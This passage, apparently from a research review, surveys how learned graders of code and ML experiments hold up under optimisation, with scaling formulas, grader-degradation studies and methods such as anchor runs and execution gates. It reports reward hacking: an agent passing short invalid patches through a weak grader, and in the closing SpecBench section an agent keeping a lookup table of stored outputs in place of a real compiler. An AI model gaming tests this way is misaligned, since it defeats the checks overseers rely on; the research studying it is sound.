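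In the formula for reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It has 85% of its maximum gain at half that distance, 61% at twice the distance, and none at 2.7 times the distance. Stopping at half the peak distance therefore loses much less of the gain than continuing to twice the peak distance. In these runs, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so the formula predicts that a run that peaked at step 100 would be back at its starting level near step 270.

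Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the true score rose higher before it fell. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training and peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues also tested a common safeguard, a penalty on the reward that grows with the KL divergence from the original policy. The penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the true score at any given distance. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

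Random error alone can't explain the fall in the true score. When the grader's errors are independent and normally distributed, as in the best-of-100 example, harder optimisation raises the true score by less than the grade, but never lowers the true score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length in answers that are already far too long.

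The general pattern is better established than the exact curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the ground truth. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-N formula, had a similar error. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of preference data. A developer therefore can't use their curves to work out how many executed programs a grader of code needs.

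The reinforcement-learning formula also gives a reason to renew the grader during training. If developers retrain it k times at equal distances along the way, and α and β stay the same each time, the gains add up to

R(d) = d (α − β log d + β log k)

Renewal therefore reduces the loss from distribution shift but does not change the α term. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail at very short distances.

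### Which errors do lasting harm?

Yang and colleagues split a predicted score into three parts:

predicted score = real score + bias + noise

The bias is the grader's average error on a particular program, and the noise is the variation from one prediction to the next. If a grader scores the same program 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on three readings and the real score is 0.4, the bias is about 0.2 and the variation around the average of 0.6 is noise.

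They then prove a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best possible one. Let J_T be the policy's average real score after T updates, J* the best achievable average, and Δ₀ the gap between them before training. The expected gap after training satisfies

J* − J_T ≤ (1 − γμ/4)^T Δ₀ + 32M²B²/μ + 4LγV/μ

Here γ is the size of each update, B is the largest bias on any program, and V is the variance of the updates, which includes the effect of the noise. The constants L and μ describe the shape of the learning problem, and the constant M limits how strongly one program can affect the policy.

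The first term shrinks towards zero as training continues. Smaller updates reduce the third term. The second term contains neither T nor γ, so neither more training nor smaller updates will change it.

The bound is very loose, however. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the gradient of the average score can't be longer than M/2, while the proof assumes that its square is at least 2μΔ₀ at the start. Together these give M²/μ ≥ 8Δ₀, so the middle term is at least 256 B²Δ₀. If the grader misjudges even one program by 1/16, B is large enough to make this term at least as large as the starting gap, and the bound no longer guarantees any improvement. The theorem is useful for identifying which kind of error training can't average away, but not for predicting how much damage that error will do.

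Some of the bias counted in B is harmless because group-based training uses only the *advantage*, which is a score minus its group's average. The table shows three programs for one task, with real scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

| Grader's bias | Predicted scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | −0.2, 0, +0.2 |
| All scores 0.2 too high | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | −0.2, 0, +0.2 |
| Scores halfway towards 0.5 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | −0.1, 0, +0.1 |
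| First score 0.6 too high | 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 | +0.2, −0.2, 0 |

The shared bias cancels even if its size differs from task to task. Compressing scores towards the middle makes the updates smaller but still in the right direction. The bias in the last row trains the policy to write more programs like its worst one. If a grader overrates some feature, it usually does so whenever the feature appears, so grading more programs doesn't remove the error.

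### A grader that became worse than guessing

Lin and colleagues tracked a grader's errors during training by executing proposals at several checkpoints. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, predicts the gain from each proposed change to a language model, using the results of 100 real experiments included in its prompt. It scores the changes before anyone has coded them, so the study's findings are more about judging plans than reading programs.

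In one run, the 100 records stayed fixed and there was no KL penalty. At each checkpoint, the researchers executed all four of the policy's proposals for each of 60 research situations it hadn't trained on, and compared the real gains with the grader's predictions.

| Measure | Step 16 | Step 64 | Step 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between predicted and real advantages | 0.69 | – | −0.42 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 72% | – | 37% |
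| Advantages with the right sign | 78% | 52% | 43% |
| Rewarded proposals that were below their group's real average | 18% | 46% | 55% |

The first row is the cosine similarity between predicted and real advantages, which is 1 when they are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exactly opposed. By step 128, the grader's feedback was pushing the policy in the wrong direction more often than not. The average predicted reward also rose above the average real reward. The gap grew sharply after step 64 and reached about 2.0 at step 96. On this scale, each gain is divided by a typical spread for its task and capped at 6.

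These measurements are noisy. In a second run, Lin and colleagues began adding new results to the records after step 16. Both runs used the same 100 records until then, but at step 16 the second run had the right sign for 68% of its advantages, ten points fewer than the first. The decline in the first run is much larger than this ten-point difference, and the second run still had the right sign for 62% of its advantages at step 128.

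Lin and colleagues also tested whether the grader became less accurate because its records were outdated or because the policy exploited its errors. They rescored proposals from the second run using the original 100 records. The grader ranked 49% of pairs correctly at step 64 and 44% at step 128, compared with 64% and 61% using the newer records. After step 16, the second policy had not trained on scores based only on the original records, so it had little opportunity to exploit the errors in those scores. Most of the decline therefore seems to have come from the proposals changing, and exploitation may explain the further drop to 37%.

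A single grader error can spread through a policy's proposals, as happened with one change to Nanochat, a small open-source language model. The change alters how many tokens Nanochat processes before each update of its weights. None of the 100 records covered it, and the grader predicted a reward between +0.7 and +1.25 when the real reward was about −1.46. The share of the policy's Nanochat proposals that included the change rose from about 30% at the start of training to 79% by step 64. In the second run, real results for seven such proposals corrected the grader, and the share fell to 8%.

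This also explains how a grader can do worse than guessing. When only some proposals in a group include the overrated change, the grader will usually rank the group in the wrong order. After 96 steps with fixed records, the policy's proposals made Nanochat worse by 0.0108 bits per byte on average, hardly better than the untrained policy's 0.0113.

Training spread the grader's correct judgements in the same way. The grader rated an optimiser based on orthogonalised momentum as helpful for OLMo-3, another family of models, and harmful for Nanochat. The optimiser's share of OLMo-3 proposals rose from 7% to 78%, and its share of Nanochat proposals fell to zero. Real runs confirmed both judgements. On held-out OLMo-3 tasks, 93% of the proposals that used the optimiser improved the result.

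A fixed grader could still produce a much better policy. With 200 fixed records, the policy's proposals improved ordinary text models by an average of 0.0148 bits per byte after 96 steps, whereas the untrained policy's proposals made them worse by 0.0079. Updating the records increased the improvement to 0.0171 with the same number of real experiments, so the fixed grader achieved about 91% of the gain over the untrained policy that updating achieved.

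That success does not contradict the poor rankings, which come from the run with 100 records. A ranking of the policy's current proposals describes the next step of training, not the progress already made. In the second run, the 16 steps before the first update had already raised the average from −0.0079 to +0.0018.

### Policies that improved without correction

Yang and colleagues trained agents to write machine-learning programs and used a frozen copy of the untrained agent to predict the programs' results. In the runs shown here, they executed none of the programs during training and didn't correct the predicted scores. Each number is the percentage of human competition entries that the agent beat, measured by executing its programs on tasks absent from training. DSBench is a second set of Kaggle tasks.

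| Agent and benchmark | Untrained | Trained on predictions | Trained on real results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, MLE-Dojo | 7.3 | 12.9 | 15.2 |
| 9 billion parameters, MLE-Dojo | 9.6 | 16.1 | 18.8 |
| 4 billion parameters, DSBench | 17.1 | 23.1 | 25.7 |
| 9 billion parameters, DSBench | 23.9 | 28.0 | 31.2 |

Training on the grader's predictions achieved between 56% and 71% of the gain from training on real execution results. It used 269 GPU-hours instead of 883 for the smaller agent and 330 instead of 1,174 for the larger one. The improvement can't have come from a stronger model's knowledge, because the grader was no more capable than the untrained agent.

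Yang and colleagues don't say what training on real results had achieved after 269 GPU-hours, so it is unclear which method achieves more with the same computing power. They also give only one set of results for each finished agent, so some differences may be due to chance. This may explain why the smaller agent did better on DSBench's regression tasks when trained on predictions (32.5) than on real results (28.3).

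*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) removed program execution from the training of software agents. The agent could still read and edit files normally, but when it tried to run something, a trained language model predicted the terminal output. When the agent submitted a patch, another trained model graded it. This grader was given the patch, the tests and a reference solution hidden from the agent, and it produced a predicted test report and a verdict of pass or fail. Grading this way is easier than judging from a description alone, but it requires someone to have written the tests.

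The grader with 32 billion parameters correctly judged 75.4% of agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified. Its precision and recall imply that it accepted 77% of the correct patches and about 27% of the wrong ones. According to real tests, training on its verdicts raised the share of tasks solved from 52.0% to 55.0% for an agent with 32 billion parameters, and from 25.6% to 30.0% for one with 4 billion. These gains are 15 and 22 tasks out of 500, and at least the smaller one could be due to chance.

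The larger agent's much bigger improvement, from 6.2% to 52.0%, came earlier, when it learned to imitate attempts by stronger agents. The grader only helped to filter those attempts. Sun and colleagues didn't train the same agents with real tests as the reward, so we don't know how much using predicted verdicts reduced the agents' performance.

Training failed with a weaker grader that gave its verdict without reasoning first. After step 20, the agent's attempts became much shorter, and Sun and colleagues report that it was submitting short, invalid patches that the grader passed. Their plot of this run shows the grader's reward and the number of turns, but not the real pass rate.

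In a separate test of graders trained on 4,000 examples each, accuracy was 57.8% without reasoning and 71.2% with it. Both graders accepted about 70% of the correct patches, so the difference in accuracy must come from the wrong ones. If 55% of the test patches were correct, as the figures for the main grader imply, the grader without reasoning accepted about 58% of the wrong patches and the one with reasoning accepted about 28%.

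### Why some runs failed and others didn't

The successful runs may have succeeded only because they stopped early. Lin and colleagues' policy with 100 fixed records would have looked successful if training had ended at step 16, and Yang and colleagues don't show whether their agents' real scores were still rising when training ended. Step counts are a poor way to compare the runs, because Lin and colleagues used 256 proposals per update and Yang and colleagues used 64 programs. KL divergence would better measure how far each policy had moved, at least between runs that use the same training method. Yang and colleagues also used a KL penalty, which may have had a similar effect to stopping earlier, based on Gao and colleagues' results.

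The kind of task probably matters too. Yang and colleagues' agents started out weak, and a weak agent can improve a lot by avoiding crashes and invalid submissions. Many such faults are visible in the code, so even a small grader can often tell which program is better. (This is a guess, because they don't report how the share of valid submissions changed.)

Lin and colleagues rejected invalid proposals before comparing gains, which left the grader with finer distinctions to make. On Nanochat, no method they tested improved the model by more than about twice the random variation between training runs. With real improvements this small, the grader's errors could easily determine which proposals the policy learned to make.

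The strength of the grader made a difference in Sun and colleagues' experiment, where training was stable with the version that reasoned before its verdict but not with the version that didn't reason. But general ability isn't enough. Yang and colleagues' grader improved the agent with as few as 4 billion parameters, while Lin and colleagues' far more capable grader ended up rewarding the wrong proposals. Good results on a fixed set of programs aren't enough either. Shum and colleagues compared two graders that selected equally well, and one of them made training collapse. Success seems to depend on whether the grader can rank the programs that the policy is currently writing, and a developer can check that only by running some of them during training.

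## How can real runs keep a grader reliable under optimisation?

Real runs during training or search show how wrong the grader is about the programs currently being generated. Four methods from 2026 make such runs on a limited budget, but differ in which programs they run and how they use the results.

### Running one group in ten

Yang and colleagues execute about 10% of the groups of programs that their policy writes. These *anchor runs* give each program in the group both a predicted and a real score. A training step works like this:

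1. The policy writes a group of programs for each task, and the grader predicts every program's score.
2. All the programs in the anchor groups also run.
3. Isotonic regression fits a rising map from predicted scores to real ones, using the pairs collected so far.
4. The map corrects the predicted scores in the other groups, while the anchor groups use their real scores.
5. The policy update combines all the groups, with extra weight on the anchor groups because their scores are less noisy.

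The weight of an anchor group, relative to 1 for any other group, is

ρ = 1 + η² / η₀²

where η² is the current mean squared error of the corrected scores on the anchor groups, and η₀² is the same error at the end of a warm-up phase. At that point ρ is 2, so anchor groups that make up 10% of the total get 18% of the weight. If the squared error then triples, ρ rises to 4 and their share to 31%.

Yang and colleagues expect training to rely on the anchor groups when a task's results are too random to predict. The weight can't ensure this alone, because if the grader is poor from the start, η² and η₀² are both large and ρ stays near 2. The map is a better safeguard. If predicted scores are unrelated to real ones, the fitted map is almost flat, so every program in a group gets nearly the same corrected score, the advantages shrink towards zero, and only the anchor groups move the policy.

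Applying an increasing function to the grader's scores can correct the spacing between them without changing their order. Suppose the grader predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for three programs, which gives advantages of −0.3, 0 and +0.3. If anchor runs show that programs with those predictions average 0.10, 0.15 and 0.65, the corrected advantages are −0.20, −0.15 and +0.35. The middle program's advantage is now negative, so the policy learns to produce it less often.

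The calibration map can't correct the grader's ranking of programs. In the earlier example, programs with real scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 got predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7. If all three kinds are equally common, isotonic regression assigns 0.5 to each. The policy then stops learning to write the overrated program, but it gets no extra reward for writing the best one. If some programs predicted at 0.9 really are that good, no function of the predicted score alone can separate them from the overrated ones.

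Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their correction shrinks the harm from bias towards zero as training continues. This result is limited, because a correction that applies an increasing function to the grader's scores can remove every program's bias only if the grader already ranks the programs correctly.

They tested each correction separately. The figures are the percentage of human competition entries that the trained agent beat:

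| Training reward | 4B agent, MLE-Dojo | 4B agent, DSBench | 9B agent, MLE-Dojo | 9B agent, DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 12.9 | 23.1 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Predictions and anchor runs, uncorrected | 13.5 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| With weighting only | 14.9 | 26.2 | 18.0 | 31.2 |
| With the map only | 15.7 | 28.1 | 19.4 | 31.7 |
| With both | 16.4 | 28.8 | 21.6 | 32.8 |
| Every program executed | 15.2 | 25.7 | 18.8 | 31.2 |

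Mixing in real scores without correction helped only a little on MLE-Dojo. The map by itself then added 2.2 to 2.8 points, and the weighting added 0.9 to 1.7.

With both corrections, the agents did better than those trained on real results alone, which is hard to explain because the theory guarantees at most the same final performance. Predicted scores might usefully distinguish between programs that all fail when run, but the improvement could also be due to chance. The table's four comparisons with full execution come from only two pairs of trained agents, since each agent was tested on both benchmarks.

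The saving in computation is much clearer. Training with both corrections took 286 GPU-hours for the smaller agent and 349 for the larger one, a little under a third of the time for full execution. The anchor runs added only 17 GPU-hours to the smaller agent's training. Based on the time for full execution, a tenth of the runs should have added about 60 GPU-hours, so perhaps some of the anchor runs overlapped with other work.

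### Running the grader's favourites

Executing one proposal in ten would be far too expensive for Lin and colleagues, who train a policy to propose changes to language models. At about $200 per run, a tenth of their 24,600 proposals would cost roughly $490,000. They made 100 runs before training, using changes from a prepared library, and another 100 in three rounds after steps 16, 40 and 64. Each round has four steps:

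1. The grader predicts the gain from proposals that the current policy has written for the training tasks.
2. The researchers select the proposals with the highest predicted gains, leaving out any whose results they already know.
3. Another model turns each selected proposal into code, and a real training run measures its gain.
4. The results go into the grader's prompt, and the policy resumes training with the updated grader.

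The grader's weights never change, but a new record can reorder its predictions, which an increasing map can't do. If the record shows that a change made Nanochat worse, the grader can lower its prediction for that change without altering its predictions for other proposals.

Lin and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the second 100 runs. The figures are real gains on new research situations after 96 training steps, in thousandths of a bit per byte:

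| Source of the second 100 runs | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Highest-rated proposals from the current policy | 17.06 |
| Random changes from the library | 14.76 |
| Random proposals from the current policy | 10.84 |

The proposals that the grader rates highest are also the most likely to be overrated, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Running them tends to expose the overestimates that the policy would otherwise learn to exploit. If a proposal does work, the run provides the grader with a record of a strong change.

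With these updates, the average predicted reward stayed less than 1 above the real one. At step 96 the gap was 0.85, compared with about 2.0 with fixed records. It fell to 0.17 at step 128, after a fourth round of 36 runs.

Random proposals from the current policy helped less than random changes from the library, which is surprising because the policy's proposals should be more relevant to what the grader has to score. Lin and colleagues suggest that random selection can miss the overrated changes or add misleading records. Differences between training runs could also explain the result.

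The averages also depend heavily on one model family, Qwen3. Its 12 research situations had an average gain of 67.6 and accounted for 79% of the total gain over all 60 situations. An average advantage of 11.5 on those 12 alone would produce the whole difference between 17.06 and 14.76. But the policy updated on its own top proposals beat the one with extra library records in 70% of the situations, so its lead was not confined to Qwen3. On Nanochat, its proposals still made the model worse by 1.9 on average. GPT-6 Sol, given 300 real results and no training, improved the model by 0.7, which is about the size of the random variation between training runs.

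Running only the top-rated proposals leaves good but underrated ones unchecked. If the grader predicts a loss for a change that would produce a large gain, the change never ranks high enough to run. Training also teaches the policy to stop suggesting it, which makes the grader's mistake harder to discover. Yang and colleagues' anchor runs can catch such mistakes because they execute whole groups of programs, including those with low predicted scores.

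### Running uncertain cases

Ko and colleagues added their execution gate to the tree-search agent AIDE, with MLE-World as the predictor:

1. A language model writes four candidate programs, and MLE-World predicts what each would print.
2. A search method uses the predictions to choose one program or to combine the four into a new one.
3. If the chosen program's predicted validation score would be a new best, it runs, however confident the prediction.
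4. If MLE-World predicts that the program will run out of time, it does not run.
5. In all other cases, the program runs only if confidence is below a threshold. Otherwise the agent uses the predicted output to write its next program.

The confidence is the probability that MLE-World assigns to the most likely exception type, counting "no exception" as a type. Ko and colleagues set the threshold at 0.50 for predicted successes and at 0.56 or 0.83 for predicted failures, depending on the search method. The thresholds differ because a program predicted to succeed typically takes 115 seconds to run, while one predicted to fail takes 3. Checking a predicted failure is therefore quick, and it returns the exact error message.

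They tested five search methods on the 17 competitions from MLE-World's training data, with three 12-hour runs per competition. The score is again the percentage of human entries beaten, and the hours are the average time spent running programs:

| Search method | Score, no gate | Score, gate | Hours, no gate | Hours, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revise one program repeatedly | 51.3 | 55.4 | 8.29 | 5.68 |
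| Compare candidates in pairs | 47.1 | 48.3 | 7.84 | 5.14 |
| Combine the candidates | 47.5 | 52.1 | 7.93 | 4.77 |
| Take the best predicted score | 50.2 | 52.9 | 8.87 | 5.98 |
| Add a bonus for uncertainty | 52.1 | 51.1 | 8.90 | 6.22 |

AIDE without MLE-World scored 45.4 and spent 9.94 hours running programs. The gate cut execution time by 30% to 40% for every method. Its effect on the score is less certain, and only the gain for combining candidates (4.7 points, with a standard error of 1.3) is clearly larger than the noise. The method with the highest score in the table, 55.4, gained 4.1 points from the gate, with a standard error of 6.4.

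Many confidently wrong predictions pass the gate. On separate test programs, Ko and colleagues counted a skipped success as an error if the predicted validation score was more than 5% off. With a threshold of 0.50, 17.8% of the skipped successes were errors. Raising the threshold to 0.90 reduced this only to 15.5%, although it meant running far more programs. One likely reason is that the threshold applies to MLE-World's confidence that the program won't crash, not to its confidence in the predicted score. A simple, tidy program can be certain to finish even when its predicted score is far off.

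The threshold of 0.50 would skip 99.6% of the running time of predicted successes in that test, so it hardly distinguishes between working programs. Most programs that MLE-World expects to succeed therefore run only if it predicts that they would set a new best. This is close to Lin and colleagues' approach of running the top-rated proposals, and it has the same weakness, since a program that is better than the current best but predicted to be worse never runs. The rule protects the final answer, because the agent submits the program with the best real validation score.

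A control experiment also suggests that confidence contributes less than the other rules. Ko and colleagues replaced the confidence gate with a coin toss that skipped half of the optional runs. They still ran every program predicted to set a new best and skipped every program predicted to time out. After eight hours, the method that takes the best predicted score reached 47.4 with random skipping and 47.2 with the confidence gate. The gate used 4.49 hours of execution, compared with 5.54 for random skipping, but part of that saving may come from running fewer of the long, successful programs.

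The thresholds rest on little evidence. Ko and colleagues chose them from three pairs of values, using one three-hour run per competition for each pair. For the method that repeatedly revises one program, the pairs gave scores of 37.4, 20.9 and 47.2, and a lot of that variation is probably due to chance.

The uncertainty bonus is meant to give underrated programs a better chance of selection. It raises a program's predicted improvement by an amount that grows as confidence falls, so an uncertain candidate can rank above one with a slightly better prediction. In a separate test that varied only this bonus, and only when the agent was improving a working program, the average score was 45.4 (standard error 2.4) with the bonus and 38.6 (standard error 3.5) without it, so the gain is suggestive at best. The bonus also addresses underrating only indirectly. For candidates that MLE-World expects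 to run cleanly, low confidence means a higher chance of a crash, so the bonus favours risky programs whether or not their predicted scores are too low. Ko and colleagues justify the bonus by showing that score predictions are less accurate when confidence is low.

The agent learns from the output of these real runs, but none of them updates MLE-World, so it would make the same mistake on a similar program later. MLE-World could be this useful without updates partly because it had already learned from about half a million executions on the same competitions, which a developer starting on a new task would not have.

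### Rewriting the grader

In Janus, Liu and colleagues' system, a language model rewrites the grader during the search. Each grader is a Python program with adjustable numbers. For battery charging, a grader might estimate a charging schedule's peak temperature and subtract a penalty if it exceeds a limit. Janus can adjust that limit in response to new results, and if that isn't enough, the language model can write a grader that also accounts for voltage.

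Compilers that tune kernels automatically, such as TVM, use an older version of this loop. The compiler ranks many versions of a kernel with a learned cost model, times a promising batch on the hardware, and retrains the model on the timings. Retraining usually changes only the model's parameters, whereas Janus can also change the kind of model and the features it uses.

Janus alternates between several activities:

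1. A language model writes new programs based on ones that have already passed a real run. The current graders score them, and they wait in a pool.
2. At regular intervals, Janus runs a program from the pool, favouring high predicted quality, high uncertainty and code unlike earlier programs.
3. At other intervals, the language model writes a new grader after seeing the ranking errors of existing ones. Janus fits its adjustable numbers to past real results and tests how well it picks out the best programs.
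4. After each batch of real results, Janus refits the leading graders and rescores the waiting programs.

Janus also sends some programs to a real run without ranking them, in case every grader underrates them. No program can become a parent of later ones until it has worked in a real run, so a grader's error can waste a run but can't directly put a bad program into the population.

Liu and colleagues tested Janus on five design problems that require slow simulations, including battery charging, network traffic control and the layout of an optical device. They compared it with a search that evolved programs in the same way but used no learned grader. On all five problems, Janus needed fewer real runs to reach 99% of that search's final improvement. The number of real runs fell from 82 to 32 for battery charging, but only from 48 to 40 for the optical device. The average reduction was 59.1%.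 Each result averages three runs.

Rewriting the graders' code made them better at finding the best programs. Liu and colleagues tested the graders on 40 later candidates for each of three problems and scored how well they ranked the top three, where 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.69 to 0.97 for battery charging, from 0 to 0.69 for network traffic and from 0.61 to 0.92 for the optical device. They had fitted the original and rewritten graders to the same real results, so the improvement came from the new code. For battery charging, the rewritten grader used peak temperature, voltage and chemical wear, which can distinguish two schedules that charge equally fast but damage the battery differently. Such a change can correct the order of programs, which applying an increasing function to the old score cannot do.

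Refitting a grader to new results doesn't guarantee an improvement. Liu and colleagues also tried a standard statistical model that predicted quality from a numerical summary of each program's code. They refitted it as real results came in, but on four of the five problems the search did worse with it than with no grader.

Janus used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many language-model tokens per real run as the search without a grader. With a weaker language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, it did worse than that search over the budget as a whole, though it finished ahead. Some of its graders run simulations that need little compute or probe how a program responds. These graders are partly quick measurements, so their results may not carry over to graders that only read code.

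### Several graders, and cautious scores

Janus normally combines several graders, giving more weight to those whose recent recommendations worked on similar programs. Liu and colleagues compared this ensemble with a single grader on two problems. On the network traffic problem, the final improvement over the starting program was 6.0% with the ensemble and 5.1% with one grader. On the optical device problem, it was 656% with the ensemble and 341% with one grader. These results favour the ensemble, but the results with one grader varied so much on the network problem that the difference there could be due to chance.

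An ensemble also gives a measure of uncertainty, because graders that disagree can't all be right. Janus adds this uncertainty to a program's priority when it decides what to run. *Conservative scoring* subtracts it, so a program scores well only if the graders agree that it is good. Adding it makes sense in Janus because the program is then run, so a mistake wastes one run but improves the graders. In reinforcement learning, most programs are never run, and the policy can exploit a high but uncertain score. Subtracting the uncertainty seems safer there, but none of the four methods does this, so these results don't show whether it would help with code.

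## Is execution itself a sound standard?

A developer wants a patch that fixes the bug, or a kernel that makes training faster. Researchers record whether the patch passed a set of tests, or how long the kernel took to run on its own. Where these measurements don't match the developer's goal, researchers count a grader's correct judgements as errors, and a search can improve the measurements without getting closer to the goal.

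### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified, the 500 software tasks on which Shum, Sun, Iyengar and their colleagues tested graders, was meant to have reliable tests. OpenAI chose the tasks in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three experts had reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, which OpenAI picked because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of at least 82 (59.4%).

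In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require one particular implementation. One task is to add Python's type hints to the output of a tool that draws class diagrams. The tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so many valid solutions fail with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests check behaviour that the description doesn't mention. One such task comes from a change that fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The tests cover all three bugs, although the description covers only one.

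The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited the tasks most likely to have faulty tests. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the 500, and the 362 tasks it didn't audit may include more. The audit also started from failures, so it was poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong programs. That error can also be large, as Iyengar found with HumanEval's original tests.

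If no model could pass any of the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score when OpenAI published the audit was 80.9%, but some models had passed tasks that should have been out of reach. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned that Django, the web framework being patched, had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI then probed one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the task text for some tasks. On such a task, a pass may reflect memory more than skill. A judge with the same memory might favour patches that resemble the official fix, and grading it against the tests would count this as correct.

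OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* says the flaws arose because the tasks came from real software projects, which left some too strict, too vague or misleading. It adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

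### How wrong labels affect a perfect judge

Suppose a judge is always right about 200 programs, of which 100 are correct. The tests fail 20 of the correct programs and pass 5 of the wrong ones. The judge then agrees with the tests on 80 correct programs and 95 wrong ones:

measured accuracy = (80 + 95) / 200 = 87.5%

The tests label 115 programs as wrong, and the judge accepts 20 of these, so its apparent false-acceptance rate is 17.4%. It also rejects 5 of the 85 programs that passed, an apparent false-rejection rate of 5.9%. If it gives a probability of 1 to each program it accepts and 0 to each it rejects, it appears overconfident, with an ECE of 0.125, and its AUC is 0.88.

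On harder tasks, test errors mainly distort the judge's false-rejection rate instead. If only 20 of the 200 programs are correct and the tests err at the same rates, they pass 16 correct programs and 9 wrong ones. The perfect judge rejects the 9 wrong ones, so its apparent false-rejection rate is 9 out of 25, or 36%.

For a judge that isn't perfect, let a be its true accuracy and e the share of wrong labels. If its errors are independent of the tests' errors,

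measured accuracy = a (1 − e) + (1 − a) e

With a = 0.9 and e = 0.125, this gives 80%. The judge's true accuracy is 10 points below a perfect judge's, but its measured accuracy is only 7.5 points below, so wrong labels also make judges look more alike.

Independence is doubtful for a judge trained on test results, since it can learn the tests' faults. A judge that correctly predicted every test result in the first example would have a measured accuracy of 100% but a true accuracy of 87.5%, and it would rank above the perfect judge. Rescaling its scores on more test results wouldn't help, because temperature scaling and isotonic regression fit the scores to the labels, including the wrong ones. The correction that turns a judge's acceptance rate into a pass rate has the same problem, because it estimates the share of programs that pass the tests rather than the share that are correct.

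### Validation scores and timers

Machine-learning programs have no tests of this kind, but their scores are uncertain in another way. An agent usually sees a validation score, measured on data it has set aside, while the benchmark ranks programs by their score on hidden test data. Lee and colleagues cite a finding that, in the corpus Zheng and colleagues built, the program with the better validation score also had the better test score in only 72.2% of pairs. An outcome predictor that forecast every validation score exactly would pick the program with the better test score no more often than that.

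Lee and colleagues point out that their selector, ForeCritic, beat this figure without running either program. However, its 71.5% accuracy on pairs of new programs is about the same as that of validation scores on the full corpus. That is still remarkable for a model that runs nothing, but it isn't evidence that reading new code is more accurate than running it.

The two kinds of evidence could also be combined. If their errors were independent, a selector with 71.5% accuracy and a validation comparison with 72.2% would agree on about 60% of pairs and be right on 87% of those. An agent could accept the choices on which they agree and spend its remaining runs on the other pairs. Independence is again an assumption, and nobody has reported the real figure.

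Noisy scores also affect search. The earlier calculation assumed that running a program reveals its exact quality, and it put the best of 100 programs 2.51 standard deviations above the average. In the same Gaussian model, 72.2% accuracy in ordering pairs implies a correlation of 0.64 between validation and test scores. The program with the best validation score would then be, on average, only 0.64 × 2.51 = 1.61 standard deviations above the average. Even this is probably too high, because Zheng and colleagues removed the closest pairs, which are the hardest to order.

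Timing can be made more reliable with more GPU time. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write fast GPU kernels, using measured speedup as the reward. They found that the same kernel's running time varied enough to destabilise training, so they gave each measurement its own GPU, ran the kernel and the reference in random order, and repeated this for 30 minutes per kernel. They split the results into seven groups, threw out measurements whose group averages varied too much, and took the median of the averages. They still had to confirm speedups above 3 on a second GPU, because false ones occasionally got through.

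This procedure takes about 12 times as long as Khan and colleagues' 153 seconds per CUDA kernel. A stricter standard for real measurements therefore strengthens the case for a learned grader. Li and colleagues also checked correctness more strictly than usual, comparing outputs on 1,000 random inputs because they had found the five used in earlier work too few.

### Programs written to pass the test

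Random error in a measurement averages out over many runs, but a search can exploit systematic error. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a data-format parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see and run tests that check each feature separately, while a hidden set checks the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a hidden test does both at once. The paper defines the *reward hacking gap* as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden tests.

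Agents nearly always reached high visible scores, but their hidden scores varied widely. The table shows four programs from the study:

| Program | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Real C compiler from the same search | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| SQL database with isolated features | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler, not built for SpecBench | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

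The first program is a 2,900-line table of stored outputs, not a compiler. The agent made it by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. AIDE, the tree search guiding the agent, had already found a real compiler of 7,900 lines, but it kept the table because the table scored higher.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked individually but failed when combined, as in the database. Larger tasks had larger gaps. The 90th percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size explains only about a fifth of the variation. Weaker models also had larger gaps, and more search steps didn't reliably close them.

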